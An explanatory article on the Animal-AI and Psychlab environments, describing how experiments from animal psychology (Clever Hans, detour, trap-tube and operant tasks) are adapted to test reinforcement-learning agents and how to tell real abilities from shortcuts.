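# Animal-AI and Psychlab: testing artificial agents with experiments from animal and human psychology

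## Why behaviour alone does not show what an agent knows or wants

Animal-AI and Psychlab are software for testing artificial agents with experiments that psychologists first designed for animals and people. Each is a simulated three-dimensional world that the agent sees in first person, as in a video game. The experimenter decides what appears, where and when, and what earns a reward. Both draw on comparative cognition, which studies how different species perceive, learn, remember and decide, mostly through controlled behavioural experiments.

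Psychlab came before Animal-AI. Thirteen researchers at DeepMind, an artificial intelligence (AI) company in London, presented it in February 2018. *Psychlab* (Leibo, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues, 2018) describes a testing room with a large computer monitor that displays stimuli. The agent stands on a platform in front of the monitor and answers by turning its gaze towards one of the items.

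Animal-AI followed in 2019, from a group at Imperial College London, the University of Cambridge and the Universitat Politècnica de València. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) describes a fenced arena that holds a single agent, coloured spheres that stand in for food, and walls, ramps, tunnels and boxes that an experimenter can use to build a task. The group first used it for a competition, the Animal-AI Olympics. A later paper with the same main title (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) presents a rebuilt version with buttons, reward dispensers and several thousand ready-made experiments.

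### How reinforcement learning works

Most agents tested in these worlds are deep reinforcement-learning agents, which are neural networks that learn by trial and error to choose actions that bring reward. At each time step the agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment returns a new observation and a numerical reward. In the 2019 version of Animal-AI, the observation is a colour image, at most 512 pixels square, together with the agent's own speed. There are nine possible actions, since the agent can push forward, backward or not at all while turning right, left or not at all. Food adds to the reward and certain zones on the floor subtract from it. Each step also subtracts 1/T, where T is the number of steps allowed, so an agent that finds nothing ends on −1 and a short route gives a higher total than a long one. An episode is one run, from the agent's placement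 to time-out or final reward. Psychlab's own experiments used a simpler scheme, with a reward of 1 for each correct trial and 0 at all other times, and one episode can contain many trials.

The rule by which an agent turns what it observes into actions is its policy. Training changes the connections of the network little by little so as to raise the total reward that the policy can expect in an episode:

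r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

The sum of rewards, in which many algorithms give later rewards less weight, does not measure how the network arrives at its actions. Suppose that in every training arena the food lies behind a blue wall. A network that heads for blue may collect as much reward as one that keeps track of which hiding places it has already checked, and the reward would not distinguish them. Heading for blue would be a shortcut, a simple rule that earns reward on a task without the ability the task is supposed to test.

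This is why it matters whether an agent has seen its test during training. Beyret and colleagues trained one agent on randomly generated mazes with a 2×2 layout until it solved 99% of them. On new layouts, it solved 78% of 3×3 mazes, 55% of mazes with a scrambled plan and 41% of circular ones. Another agent, which had trained only among scattered walls and had seen nothing like a maze, solved 39% of the circular mazes. The first agent's 99% score on the 2×2 mazes was therefore a poor guide to whether it could find its way through mazes in general.

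### One behaviour, several mechanisms

By 2018 agents could navigate, forage and play laser tag in rich virtual worlds. Leibo and colleagues built Psychlab because these achievements were hard to interpret. A task in a rich world usually draws on several abilities and allows several strategies, so an observer cannot tell from success alone which ability an agent or a human player has acquired.

Researchers who study animal behaviour have faced this problem for much longer. Philosophers call it underdetermination, which means that the evidence fits more than one hypothesis and does not settle which to believe. Scrub jays, for example, hide food and come back for it later. A jay that has hidden food while another jay was present will often return and move it in private. Voudouris, Cheke and Halina give three possible explanations in *The Future Is Computational Comparative Cognition*. The jay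 may reason that the onlooker remembers the place and means to steal the food. It may have learned only that food tends to vanish when other jays are around. Or the presence of other jays may cause stress, and stress may make a jay hide and re-hide food more. Elske van der Vaart and colleagues proposed the stress explanation in 2012, and their simulated bird, which had no grasp of other minds, behaved like real jays in the laboratory.

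That match does not prove the stress account. In 2023 Johanni Brea and colleagues compared two computer models of food-hiding birds, one that replays past events and one that links cues of place and time to states such as hunger. Both reproduced the real birds' behaviour. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) likewise argues that machines with very different internal computations can produce identical outputs, so testing outputs alone is not enough.

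### Clever Hans and the control condition

The best-known warning in the field is the case of Hans, a horse whose owner, Wilhelm von Osten, had taught him to answer questions by tapping a hoof. Asked for three times four, Hans tapped twelve times, and he spelled out words in a code of taps. Von Osten began to exhibit him in public in 1904, according to the Center for Inquiry (2013). That year a commission that included zoologists, a psychologist, a horse trainer and a circus manager examined Hans and found no trickery, according to the course provider FutureLearn. The commission was right that nobody was cheating, and it passed the case to a young psychologist, Oskar Pfungst.

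Pfungst compared questions whose answer the questioner knew with questions whose answer nobody present knew. His book on the case, *Clever Hans*, reports that the horse read numerals from cards correctly in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew the number, and in 8% of 49 tests when he did not. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 right. When the two men repeated each test knowing the sum, he got 29 of 31.

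Comparing rival explanations of a behaviour depends on a control condition, a version of the task that removes or changes one factor so that the explanations predict different results. If the horse Clever Hans could add, he should have answered correctly just as often when the questioner didn't know the answer, but if he was taking the answer from the questioner, he should have done much worse.

Pfungst then had to find out how the answer reached Hans. Von Osten believed that Hans could hear a question spoken only in the mind, but Hans did just as well when Pfungst did not ask the question at all. Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans got 89% of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not. He was responding to movements of the questioner's head. After asking, the questioner leaned forward very slightly, which started Hans tapping, and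 at the right count gave a tiny upward jerk of the head, which stopped him. Questioners made both movements unintentionally.

An earlier attempt with smaller blinders had been much less clear, and it shows how a control that only partly removes a factor can support the wrong explanation. In 39 of those 108 tests, Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had peered round the edge. Von Osten counted these as tests without sight. Counted that way, a little over half of the "unseen" answers were correct, which would have suggested that Hans needed no visual cue.

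AI researchers have had similar surprises. In *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz describe neural networks that name the objects in photographs about as accurately as people do, but fail on copies with changes too small for a person to notice. The networks had relied mostly on surface features such as texture.

Failure is no easier to interpret than success. The same authors describe early experiments in which dogs could not find a reward after the experimenter had moved it while it was hidden in a container. Later work found that the container distracted the dogs. Differences in motivation can also look like differences in ability. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, a review of research on birds, cites a study that gave two hundred pheasant chicks three foraging problems. No chick was consistently better across all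 three, and the review attributes the differences mainly to motivation rather than ability. Beyret and colleagues began their Animal-AI tests with simple food retrieval for this reason, since an agent's failure to find food behind a wall means little if it does not reliably go for food in an empty arena.

The rival explanations are somewhat different for artificial agents. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) sorts them by whether they come from the agent's input, its training, or the way researchers measured the result. For instance, a chatbot may keep gambling because its instructions hinted at hidden patterns in the game.

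### Is associative learning the default explanation?

In animal research, the rival explanation is very often associative learning, a family of processes in which experience strengthens or weakens the link between events. In classical conditioning, a dog that regularly hears a bell before being fed starts to salivate at the bell. In operant conditioning, consequences change behaviour. A cat shut in a puzzle box tries many things, and next time it is more likely to do whatever happened to open the box. This research inspired reinforcement learning in computers.

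Many researchers have treated associative learning as the default hypothesis. They often appeal to a rule the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed in the 1890s. As worded in *The hidden side of animal cognition research*, a survey of scientists, the rule is that nobody should explain an animal's activity by a higher psychological process if a lower one will fairly account for it.

The usual defence of this default is that associative learning is simpler and more widespread than, say, causal reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* collects strong objections to this defence. There are several kinds of simplicity, and they can favour different hypotheses about the same behaviour. The argument that associative learning is widespread risks circularity, since researchers who attribute every ambiguous case to it will find it everywhere. Calling the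 associative explanation the "null hypothesis" doesn't justify the default either. In statistics, the null hypothesis holds that a factor had no effect, and the design of the experiment and the mathematics of the test justify giving it priority. "The crow learned by association" is a positive claim about a mechanism and lacks that justification. On one reading, Morgan himself argued from evolution rather than simplicity. He thought higher faculties ought to be rarer because they evolved out of lower ones, but this reasoning is little help with neural networks, which did not evolve from earlier organisms.

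An ingenious critic can also invent an associative explanation for almost any result after seeing it, but an explanation that could fit any result rules nothing out. A critic who suspects that an animal is following a learned rule should state the rule precisely enough to predict where the animal will make mistakes.

Training by reward explains how a reinforcement-learning agent acquired its policy, but not whether the finished network keeps a record of where the food went or merely reacts to a colour. An associative explanation is still especially tempting as the default for these agents, because reward shaped everything in the network. Starzak and Gray, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, allow a similar division in animals, where association explains how an animal picks up causal information and a cognitive model explains how it combines that information. On this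 view the two kinds of explanation need not compete, and the useful question is which specific process produces each behaviour.

### Testing for success and testing for signatures

In a conference abstract, *The signature testing approach to the evolution of intelligence*, Taylor (2015) complains that for over a century researchers have mostly asked whether an animal can solve a problem. He calls this success-testing. Many mechanisms can produce a success, so success alone does little to narrow down the explanation. In *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*, Taylor, Bastos and colleagues (2022) recommend looking instead for signatures, which are characteristic patterns of errors, limits and biases. A hypothesis then has to account for the mistakes as well as the correct answers.

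Pfungst printed a sample series of the taps that Hans gave when nobody knew the number on the card. For 8 the horse tapped 14 times, for 4 he tapped 8, for 7 he tapped 9, for 10 he tapped 17 and for 3 he tapped 9. He tapped too many times in every case, and usually far too many. A horse that counted badly should miss by one or two in either direction, but a horse that was waiting for a signal to stop would keep tapping when no signal came. The pattern is only suggestive, since Hans tapped too few times in some other tests, but it points towards the right mechanism, which a score of 8% alone does not.

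Signatures differ in how many explanations they rule out, and some rule out very few. Razavi, in *Old ideas, new twist*, doubts that signature testing is as new as it sounds, because some of the better studies of mind-reading in apes already narrowed the hypotheses in this way. He also doubts that it can solve the strongest version of the problem, and he seems to be right, because two mechanisms might in principle share their errors as well as their successes. Signature testing can still shorten the list of candidate mechanisms.

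### What the animal would have done otherwise

The psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson gave the general form of the argument in 1990. They argued that researchers can't identify the mental state behind an animal's behaviour unless they know how it would have behaved under certain other conditions. A single observation, however striking, cannot show this. *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?* (1990), a philosophical paper, likewise argues that one-off episodes cannot be interpreted and that researchers must study whole classes of circumstances.

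Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, argue that experimenters can tell whether beliefs and desires lie behind an animal's behaviour only by testing it where actions have unusual consequences. Evolution has fitted animals to their surroundings, so in a natural setting even behaviour with no belief or desire behind it will look rational. In Heyes and Dickinson's example, a pigeon had learned that a small visual signal meant food, and pecked at the signal. The experimenters then arranged that any peck cancelled the food. The pecking died away, but once the bird held back, the signal came before food again and the pecking returned. The bird went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. A pigeon that pecked because it believed pecking would bring food should not have started again just when holding back was working.

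The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff had objected that no hypothesis about a mind can be tested on its own, because a defender can always revise some background assumption instead. Heyes and Dickinson accept this. If behaviour stays the same after a change that ought to matter, the animal may lack the belief or desire in question, or the experimenter may have changed the wrong thing. No single test is decisive, so evidence has to accumulate over many tests.

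An artificial agent's training arenas are the nearest thing it has to a natural setting. In those arenas, a shortcut and a real ability can produce exactly the same behaviour, as they did for the agent that solved 99% of its 2×2 mazes. Outside them, the experimenter has an advantage over anyone who works with pigeons, because a pigeon remembers its first test when it takes the next one. A programmer can freeze a trained network, clear its short-term memory and run it in two arenas that differ by one wall. This comes close to observing what the same agent would have done if only that wall had been different.

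Suppose an agent sees food roll behind a wall on its left and then goes right. It may have lost track of the food, or it may have tracked the food but been heading for something else, such as the brightest patch in view. Researchers therefore need to find out both what the agent represents and what its goal is. What it represents is the information about its surroundings that it keeps and uses when it acts. Its goal is the outcome its behaviour aims at, which may differ from the reward that trained it. A hidden-food task is evidence about what the agent represents only if the agent wants food. Researchers can test its goal by, for example, spoiling a reward after training to see whether the agent still works for it, but the result means little unless the agent can register the change.

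## How an experiment is built in the Animal-AI arena

An Animal-AI experiment begins as a short text file in YAML, a format that people can read and edit without programming. The file lists every object in the arena with its position, size and colour, and sets a time limit and a passing score. Animal-AI builds the arena from this file. The arena measures 40 units by 40, with a tiled floor and a white picket fence on all four sides, and the agent is one unit wide. Each position has three coordinates, the second of which is the height, so (20, 0, 20) is the centre of the floor.

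Animal-AI places the agent first and then the other objects in the order the file lists them. If two objects overlap, one ends up somewhere else. In an example from Voudouris and colleagues, a ramp that should have stood beside a blue wall in the middle of the arena landed in a corner. This kind of error can change what a task tests without anyone noticing, so the group also provides a graphical editor that draws a red border around overlapping objects. One file can hold several arenas, which the agent enters one after another, either as separate tests or within a single episode.

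### What the agent can do and see

At each step the agent takes one of its nine combinations of pushing and turning. Each turn is 6 degrees, so turning around takes 30 steps. The agent can climb gentle ramps and move objects by driving into them, but it can't jump or pick anything up. Beyret and colleagues kept the body simple to avoid failures caused by a complicated body or a long list of actions rather than by a lack of the ability being tested. The game engine Unity supplies the physics, including gravity, friction and collisions.

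The experimenter also chooses what the agent receives. This can be a camera image, in colour or in grey and as small as 4 pixels wide, or a set of rays that fan out horizontally from the agent and return the type and distance of the objects they hit. Agents learn faster from rays and need less computing power, but rays directly provide information that an agent with a camera has to learn to extract from the image, such as that a small green patch is food 12 units away. The experimenter can add the agent's speed, its health (a running indicator of reward) and its coordinates. Coordinates can make a navigation task much easier, because the agent doesn't have to work out where it is, as a rat in a maze does.

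People can take the same tests with the arrow keys or a game controller, but they don't get the same information as the learning agents described below. People see 1,200 by 800 pixels, over 200 times as many as the 64 by 64 that the agents received.

### Objects and their counterparts in animal research

Ramps, walls and tunnels stay where the experimenter puts them. Walls and tunnels can be opaque or transparent, and a transparent wall lets the agent see food that it cannot reach in a straight line. The agent can push a light block, a heavy block with twice the mass, blocks shaped like a U, an L or a J, and a hollow box with an open top. It can also use the U-shaped block as a tool to pull or push things.

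Most of the remaining features copy something that experimenters do with animals.

| Feature of the arena | How it works | Counterpart in animal research |
|---|---|---|
| Green and yellow spheres | Bigger spheres are worth more; a green one ends the episode | Food |
| Red spheres | Touching one lowers the reward | Unpleasant stimuli such as electric shocks |
| Hot zones (orange) and death zones (red) | A hot zone drains reward ten times as fast as time alone; a death zone costs 1 and ends the episode | Unpleasant stimuli; death zones also stand in for the no-go areas of elevated mazes |
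| Trees and dispensers | They release food after a delay | Falling fruit; the food magazines of a laboratory |
| Button on a pillar | A press produces food with a probability that the experimenter sets | The lever in an operant chamber |
| Sign boards | They show arrows, letters, shapes or random patterns | Neutral signals in conditioning experiments |
| "Lights out" periods | The agent's image or rays turn to zeros | Switching off the lights, or putting a screen in front of the apparatus |
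| Initial freeze | The agent watches for a set number of steps while everything else keeps moving | Holding an animal back while the experimenter sets up the task |
| Loss of reward at each step | The agent loses 1/t per step, where t is the time limit | Withholding food before a test |

Some spheres gain or lose value as the episode goes on, so an agent may do better by waiting. Others are decoys, which Animal-AI's *Releases* page describes as grey spheres that behave like food but have no reward value. Experimenters can use them to check whether an agent is seeking food or any round object.

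### How the score works

Suppose the time limit is 500 steps, the pass mark is 0.5, and the arena contains one green sphere worth 1. An agent that reaches the sphere at step n scores

1 − n/500

With a pass mark of 0.5, an agent that takes 150 steps to reach the food scores 0.70 and passes. If 20 of those steps cross a hot zone, it loses 130/500 for the ordinary steps and 200/500 for the hot ones, and fails with 0.34. An agent that avoids the hot zone but takes 300 steps scores 0.40 and also fails, although it found the food. A pass mark of 0 would test only whether the agent finds the food, while 0.5 also tests whether it does so fairly quickly.

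Very different failures can get almost the same score. An agent that never moves scores −1, and one that enters a death zone on its first step scores −1.002. Researchers can tell them apart by recording the agent's position and reward at every step. The recorded path can also reveal differences between successful agents. In a maze with food at the end of each of eight arms, an agent that keeps returning to arms it has already emptied may still collect everything in time, but its path suggests that it doesn't remember where it has been.

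The deduction of 1/t per step stands in for hunger. Experimenters often withhold food before a test so that animals will go for it promptly, although Voudouris and colleagues note that recent studies of great apes use special treats instead. The analogy is loose because hunger affects an animal during the test itself, whereas the deduction affects an agent during training, when slow policies earn less reward than quick ones. Once training is over and the network is fixed, a shorter time limit will not make an agent act faster if its only input is an image. Experimenters can remove both the time limit and the deduction by setting t to 0.

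### Varying what should not matter

Because an arena is only text, a program can write thousands of them. A tool that comes with Animal-AI takes a template and fills in random colours, options from a list, or values that depend on other values. Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether an agent relies on the colour of a wall. Four wall colours, food on the left or the right, and three starting distances make 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 arenas. Each colour appears equally often with food on each side, so colour does not predict where the food is. If the agent succeeds only when the wall is blue, it was probably using wall colour as a shortcut.

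Varying the wall colour in training serves a different purpose from varying it only in the test. An agent that trains with walls of every colour gains nothing by relying on one of them, so it is less likely to learn that shortcut. If an agent trains only with blue walls, testing it with other colours shows whether it learned to rely on blue.

Voudouris and colleagues count over 260,000 ready-made basic tasks, over 12,000 on hidden objects and over 5,000 on what objects can be used for, in addition to the 900 tasks from the 2019 competition. But automatic variation covers only the factors that an experimenter thinks to list. Wilhelm von Osten, for example, would not have listed his own head movements, because he didn't know that his horse, Clever Hans, was responding to them.

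### Random and hand-coded agents

Guessing between two doors succeeds 50% of the time, but it is much harder to calculate how often an agent acting at random would find food in an arena full of ramps and walls. Voudouris and colleagues therefore measure the chance baseline by running a random agent. Theirs picks one of the nine actions with equal probability, repeats it for about five steps and then picks again. The baseline depends partly on how the random agent is written. The repetition, for example, probably raises it a good deal, because an agent that picked afresh at every step would mostly jitter on the spot and find food less often.

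The hand-coded agents follow fixed rules. The one for foraging casts 45 rays across the 60 degrees in front of it and steers towards any food they hit. When it gets stuck, it pushes forward to the left or the right at random until it comes free. It doesn't learn, plan or keep a record of where it has been. If an agent like this solves a task, the task doesn't require those abilities, even if its designer meant it to test them.

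Voudouris and colleagues compared these agents with two that learn. Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues published in 2017, runs the current policy for a while and then increases the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. It limits how far the policy can shift in one update, because a large change based on a small sample of experience can ruin a working policy. Dreamer-v3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues published in 2023, also learns a model that predicts the results of actions, and improves its policy using sequences the model generates. It had previously done very well in the video game Minecraft. The version in these experiments had 200 million adjustable parameters.

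### Foraging

In the foraging experiment, a tree in the middle of the arena drops ten pieces of food. The agent starts near one side, facing a random direction, and has to collect all ten before its health runs out. PPO and Dreamer-v3 each trained on this task for one million steps. The researchers then ran PPO, Dreamer-v3, the random agent and the hand-coded agent for 100 episodes each.

PPO, Dreamer-v3 and the hand-coded agent all beat the random agent. Voudouris and colleagues describe the three as performing similarly, but in their statistical tests PPO ranked roughly halfway between the random agent and the other two. The tests found no significant difference between Dreamer-v3 and the hand-coded agent.

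A perfect forager would plan the shortest route through all ten pieces. Dreamer-v3 could have earned its score without planning routes, because the hand-coded agent did about as well by only steering towards food in front of it. A more modest reading therefore seems safer than the researchers' view that these scores are evidence of efficient foraging that comes close to maximising reward.

### The operant chamber

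The second experiment copies the operant chamber, a box in which a hungry animal learns by trial and error to press a lever for food. In the Animal-AI version, a button near one side of the arena has walls on three of its sides, so the agent has to approach it from the front. Pressing the button makes food appear about three units away. The agent starts at a random place and has to press the button and then collect the food.

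A random agent will rarely do this by accident, and an agent that never gets a reward has nothing to learn from. Animal trainers solve this problem by shaping, which means rewarding easy steps towards the behaviour they want. The researchers similarly used a curriculum of five stages. In the first, the agent started directly in front of the button, where it was likely to press it by accident. It started further back in the next two stages, at a random point on a line across the middle of the arena in the fourth, and anywhere in the arena in the fifth. Each stage lasted 400,000 steps and mixed in all the earlier ones. Other agents trained only on the final task for the same total of two million steps. Every agent then took 100 test episodes.

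Dreamer-v3 learned the task with or without the curriculum, but did better with it (p = 0.036 after correction for the number of comparisons), even though the agent with the curriculum met the full task only in the last 400,000 steps, mixed with easier starts. However, the test compared only one trained network with another, and training the same algorithm twice can give noticeably different results. The p-value is therefore stronger evidence that these two networks differed than that the curriculum caused the difference.

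PPO never learned to press the button without the curriculum. With it, PPO solved some of the arenas, but Voudouris and colleagues found that neither PPO agent differed significantly from the random agent. The hand-coded agent didn't either, although they describe it as above chance in the main text of their paper. Only colour marks the side of the pillar that the agent has to press, and rays don't detect colour, so the hand-coded agent could reach the pillar and still miss the button.

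The researchers present both experiments as demonstrations, and neither includes a control for what the agent learned. The button stood in the same place in every stage, so Dreamer-v3 may have learned to look for the button, or to go to that part of the arena and push. Moving the button to the opposite side would help separate the two explanations, and would mean changing a few numbers in the text file.

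### A version with legs

*Articulated Animal AI* (Lucas and Prémont-Schwarz, 2024) replaces the simple spherical agent with a soft, four-legged body. To walk, the agent has to control each of its eight joints. The tests largely follow the categories of the Animal-AI competition, with an extra one for crossing rough ground, and each has a difficulty setting from 0 to 10. Holes in the floor replace penalty zones. The agent also gains a small reward at every step, which adds up to 0.5 over a full episode, whereas the original agent would lose 1.

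Lucas and Prémont-Schwarz justify their version partly by saying that experimenters must set every position in Animal-AI by hand. That is mistaken, since the 2019 configuration files could already randomise position, rotation, size and colour. Their more useful addition is a curriculum that runs itself. For each test at each difficulty, the program tracks the average reward μ and its spread σ over ten episodes, and it computes

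z = σ / (|μ| + 10⁻⁷)

The program is more likely to choose a task with a higher z next, because an agent's results are expected to vary most on tasks that it is just learning or has begun to forget. But the formula can also give a high z to a task simply because its average reward is near zero. A task with an average reward of 0.01 and a spread of 0.1 gets a z of about 10, while a task with an average of 1 and a spread of 0.5 gets only 0.5. Averages near zero are possible here because bumping into a wall lowers the reward by 1, so the program might keep returning to a task merely because its gains and losses cancel out.

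Lucas and Prémont-Schwarz report no results from trained agents. Legs make the agent more like an animal, but a legged agent that fails a memory test may just be bad at walking, which is the problem the simple body was meant to avoid.

### Animal-AI in 2026

Developers were still updating Animal-AI in 2026, seven years after its first release. Release 6.2.0, the latest in the Python package's version history, downloads the first build of the arena that can hold several agents at once, though human players and the standard training interface are still limited to one agent. Release 6.0.0 switched to the project's own copy of the software that connects Unity to Python. PyPI's *recent updates for mlagents-envs-aai* (2026), from the public index of Python packages, dates that copy to 21 March 2026, so release 6.2.0 is probably later.

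Three of the package's major releases, including 6.0.0, are incompatible with the versions before them. The arena's appearance has also changed. Opaque walls now have a brickwork pattern that some earlier versions lacked, and the grey blocks used to look like cardboard or wood. After one overhaul of the controls and graphics, the developers warned in the Animal-AI changelog that agents trained on earlier versions might perform differently. Researchers who repeat an old experiment in a new version without retraining the agent are therefore changing more than the factor they mean to test.

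## The Animal-AI Testbed: detours, tools and a comparison with children

The Animal-AI Testbed is a fixed set of 900 arenas, made up of 300 tasks in three variants each. The variants differ in small ways, such as where the agent starts or how large the food is. The Animal-AI group adapted most of the tasks from published experiments on animals and used the testbed to score entries in its 2019 competition, the Animal-AI Olympics. The tasks fall into ten levels of 30. Level 1 has food in an open arena, and later levels add obstacles, penalty zones, unfamiliar colours, periods of darkness, hidden food and finally objects that the agent has to use as tools.

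In a laboratory, an experimenter can stop a trial as soon as the animal has chosen one of two options. The Testbed has no experimenter to do this, so its designers often start the agent on a raised blue platform. The agent can drop off either side but can't climb back, so its first choice is final. To pass, the agent usually has to collect as much food as it can within the time limit.

### Why the organisers kept the tests secret

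Crosby, Beyret and colleagues (2020) report in *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* that 60 teams worked on their agents for four months. The teams had the arena and all its objects, and could build any training arenas they liked. They knew roughly which abilities the tests covered but never saw the tests. When a team submitted an agent, it learned only how many tests the agent had passed.

Researchers who study animals often count only an animal's first encounter with a new apparatus, because after practice it may simply repeat the movements that worked. Practice is a bigger problem with artificial agents, which can train on a task millions of times. If the teams had seen the tests, their agents could have learned a separate shortcut for each one.

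Teams could still gradually fit their agents to the hidden tests by keeping changes that raised their total score and dropping changes that lowered it. Hidden tests also make failure harder to interpret. An agent that drives into a transparent wall may never have encountered one in training, since the organisers didn't control what teams trained on. The organisers later published all 900 arenas. Beyret and colleagues had already said that anyone using the tests after their release should disclose how they trained their agent.

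### Detour tasks with animals

In a detour task, the subject can reach a visible reward only by first moving away from it. The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler, who worked on Tenerife in the 1910s, described a dog that immediately ran round a fence when food lay some way behind it. When the food lay just on the other side, the same dog stood with its nose against the fence. The dog could evidently find the way round, so the nearness of the food must have made the difference.

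Researchers have used detours to study spatial reasoning, since the animal has to work out that a path leading away from the food will end at the food, and self-control, since it has to hold back from going straight ahead. The cylinder task is meant to isolate self-control. Food sits in the middle of a tube that lies across the animal's path, with open ends to the left and right. In *The Evolution of Self-Control* (2014), Evan MacLean and colleagues gave this task to animals of many species. Each animal first learned to take food from the ends of an opaque tube, which the experimenters then replaced with a transparent one. They counted a trial as correct if the animal went to an open end without first touching the front. Because the animal already knew the route, they interpreted an attempt to grab the food through the front as a lapse of self-control.

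However, an animal that has never encountered a transparent object may not know that anything is in the way. In 2018, Jayden van Horik and colleagues tested this with pheasants they had reared under the same conditions. Birds that had experience with a transparent barrier did better on a transparent cylinder, and vice versa. Birds that were more persistent in a separate task also made more attempts to get the food through the transparent surface. A difference in cylinder scores between two species might therefore reflect their experience with transparent objects or their persistence in trying to get food.

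The animal's behaviour after the first collision is more informative. An animal that doesn't recognise the obstacle is likely to bump into it at first, even if it has excellent self-control. An animal that keeps pushing after several collisions has had a chance to learn that the way is blocked, so inexperience is a weaker explanation, although persistence might still explain the behaviour.

### Detours in the arena

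The Testbed has 45 detour arenas, 36 with barriers and nine with cylinders, which can be opaque or transparent. An opaque barrier hides the food, so the agent has to search for it or remember where it was. A transparent barrier keeps the food in view, so the agent doesn't need memory, but an agent that steers towards food may drive into the barrier.

Crosby and colleagues checked whether simply steering towards food could be enough to pass the tests. They wrote an agent that adds up the colours in the left and right halves of its image, then turns towards the colours of food and away from red. It passed none of the 45 detour arenas, while the best entry passed 31%. On 27 tests that involved gravity and food resting on other objects, it passed 41% and the best entry passed 44%. Success on those 27 tests is therefore weak evidence that an agent understands gravity or support.

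The detour result rules out one shortcut, but an agent could also get round a wall by heading for the food until something blocks it, following the edge of the obstacle until the way is clear, and then heading for the food again. Roboticists call such rules bug algorithms. In 1987 Vladimir Lumelsky and Alexander Stepanov proved that versions of them reach any reachable target on a flat surface if the robot knows its own position and the target's. Such a robot needs no map and doesn't compare routes, so getting round a wall isn't enough to show that an agent planned its route.

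The length of the route can help to tell planning from wall-following. Suppose a wall 20 units long runs across the arena, from 10 to 30 units from the left fence. The agent starts 15 units in front of the wall and the food lies 15 units behind it, both 15 units from the left fence. Ignoring the width of the agent's body, the route round the left end is

2 × √(5² + 15²) ≈ 31.6 units

and the route round the right end is

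2 × √(15² + 15²) ≈ 42.4 units

In a mirror image of this arena, the right-hand route is shorter. An agent that always follows walls to the left will take the short route in one arena and the long route in the other, while an agent that compares routes should take the short one in both.

An agent that always heads for the nearer end of the wall would also pass this control. To detect this, the experimenter can make the wall transparent and add a second wall behind it that blocks the nearer route, so that the agent can see the dead end from its starting point. An agent that compares whole routes should take the longer one immediately, while one that heads for the nearer end will have to turn back. Starting the agent on a raised platform would prevent it from correcting that mistake.

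A further control tests why the agent goes around the wall by leaving no food behind it. If the agent still circles the wall, it may have learned a habit of exploring behind walls.

In 2019 the entrants mostly failed at an earlier stage. According to the Animal-AI Olympics website, the winning agent, Trrrrr, had the best score with barriers, 12 out of 36, and the top ten teams averaged 12%. Entrants did better with cylinders, where the best score was 7 out of 9 and the average was 48%. But the nine cylinder arenas are variants of only three tasks, so an agent could score very well by solving just two of them.

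The agents' paths revealed more than their scores. In one arena, the food was visible behind a transparent barrier. Trrrrr and the runner-up, ironbar, both drove into the barrier and kept pushing forward. They behaved much like Köhler's dog at the fence, but this doesn't show that they lacked self-control. A network that had learned to move towards green patches would do the same, and so might one that had rarely encountered transparent walls. An experimenter could separate the last two explanations by training two copies of an agent, one with transparent walls that never block the food and one without any. If only the first copy solves the detour task, familiarity with transparent walls explains the difference.

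### Does moving the food count as an irrelevant change?

Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, interpreted the results of two other detour tasks as a sign of shortcuts. Both tasks used a Y-shaped fence instead of the solid blocks the agents had encountered before. In one, the food lay inside the Y and the agent faced the point from outside. In the other, the agent started inside and the food lay at the point. Trrrrr passed the first and did very poorly on the second. The researchers argue that such an irrelevant change would not affect an agent able to make detours.

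The change may matter, though. An agent that starts outside the point and pushes straight ahead may slide outwards along a slanting wall and end up near the open side. An agent that did the same from inside would get stuck in the corner. If so, the first arena is easier to pass by accident, and the second is the better test of whether an agent can make a detour.

Their statistics for the whole group of 30 AIs don't show that the starting position mattered either. They compared each fence arena with an earlier detour that used solid blocks. The difference was significant for the second fence arena (p = 0.031) and just short of significant for the first (p = 0.054). These two results are almost the same, and to show an effect of starting position, they would have needed to compare the fence arenas directly with each other.

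### Trap tubes and string-pulling

The trap-tube task tests whether an animal foresees the result of moving an object. Food lies in a transparent tube that has a hole with a trap beneath it. If the animal pushes the food one way, the food comes out at the end, but if it pushes the other way, the food falls into the trap. Elisabetta Visalberghi and Luca Limongelli gave the task to four capuchin monkeys in 1994, and one learned to solve it. They then turned the tube over, so the trap was on top and could no longer catch anything. The monkey still avoided the trap, which suggested that it had learned a rule about which end to push from and did not understand what the trap did.

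This control is weaker than it looks. Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues point to a 2005 study by Silva and colleagues in which adult humans also sometimes avoided a harmless trap, although they knew that things don't fall upwards. Avoiding the trap has no downside, so even someone who knows it is harmless has no reason to stop avoiding it.

In one Animal-AI version, the food lies between two blocks and near a death zone. Pushing the right block knocks the food into the zone, but pushing the left one does not. An experimenter could improve on the upside-down tube by replacing the death zone with ordinary floor and moving the left block further away. With a limit of 500 steps, taking 50 extra steps reduces the reward by 0.1. An agent that understands the danger should now push the right block because it is nearer, while one that has learned "push the left block" should still go to the left.

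String-pulling tests whether an animal will use one object to bring another within reach. The Animal-AI agent can't grip anything, so in its version of the task the food lies in a death zone and the agent has to drag it out with a block. In an example from Voudouris and colleagues, only the U-shaped block works. The agent can't pull, so it must either turn its back on the food and push one part of the block, or reverse into the block while watching the food.

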